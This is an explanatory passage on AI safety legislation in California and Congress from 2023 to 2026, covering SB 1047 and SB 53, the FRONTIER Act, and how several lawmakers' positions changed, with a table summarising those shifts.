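Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. By then he had the report he had commissioned from a panel of experts, but the legislation had changed more than the evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the new bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" and noted that it did not set particular standards for what developers disclose. Newsom's two decisions are consistent if he wanted less proof for a disclosure law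 than for a law that could block a model's release.

Congress argued in 2025 largely about which level of government should regulate AI. The House voted in May to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters complained mainly about conflicting state rules, not poor evidence. But because there was no federal law, the measure would have had much the same effect as deciding to wait.

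By 2026 several of the earlier critics were sponsoring or supporting bills themselves.

| Politician | Position in 2023–24 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 | Signed SB 53, mainly a disclosure law, in September 2025 |
| Zoe Lofgren | Opposed SB 1047 for lack of evidence | Supported bills in June 2026 to test models and record their flaws |
| Ro Khanna | Urged a veto of SB 1047 | Called in September 2026 for certification of new models |
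| Scott Peters | Urged a veto of SB 1047 | Co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 |
| Jay Obernolte | Signed the 2023 letter that questioned AI safety research | Led the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 |

Khanna changed his position the most. Gold reports that his plan also includes a new federal agency, liability for companies and criminal penalties. These make it tougher in some respects than the bill he had wanted Newsom to veto.

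Peters and Obernolte also changed their positions considerably. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists both among the bill's sponsors. According to BillTrack50, the bill would have licensed independent organisations assess the largest developers' safety frameworks. Peters explained his support by saying that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Capitol Releases). But the shift may partly reflect a preference for federal over state regulation, because the bill would also block new state rules on audits and incident reports. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued in 2024 that California should leave the subject to Congress.

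Lofgren has been the most consistent. In 2024 she and Eshoo praised the public reporting duties in SB 1047, though they opposed the bill. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, supported bills that would give the federal AI testing centre a legal basis and have NIST run a database of AI flaws, modelled on its existing one for software vulnerabilities. Both would produce the kind of evidence she had found lacking.

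Campaigners for stricter rules did not wait for reviewed studies either. On 16 September 2026, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits. Their letter, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) published, cites the summer's security incidents and whistleblower accounts, but no research. The incidents are good evidence that developers can fail to notice what their models are doing, which supports the case for audits. They are much weaker evidence for the groups' claim that advanced AI clearly poses "plausibly existential risks".

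That month senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would shift the burden of proof to developers. The commerce secretary could ask them to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. Drug regulation works similarly, since a manufacturer must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Legislators would no longer need to prove that a particular model was dangerous, but the secretary would still have to judge proof that came largely from the developers' own tests.

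The talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill and no committee would take one up before the November election. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won the House seat Pelosi was giving up in that election.
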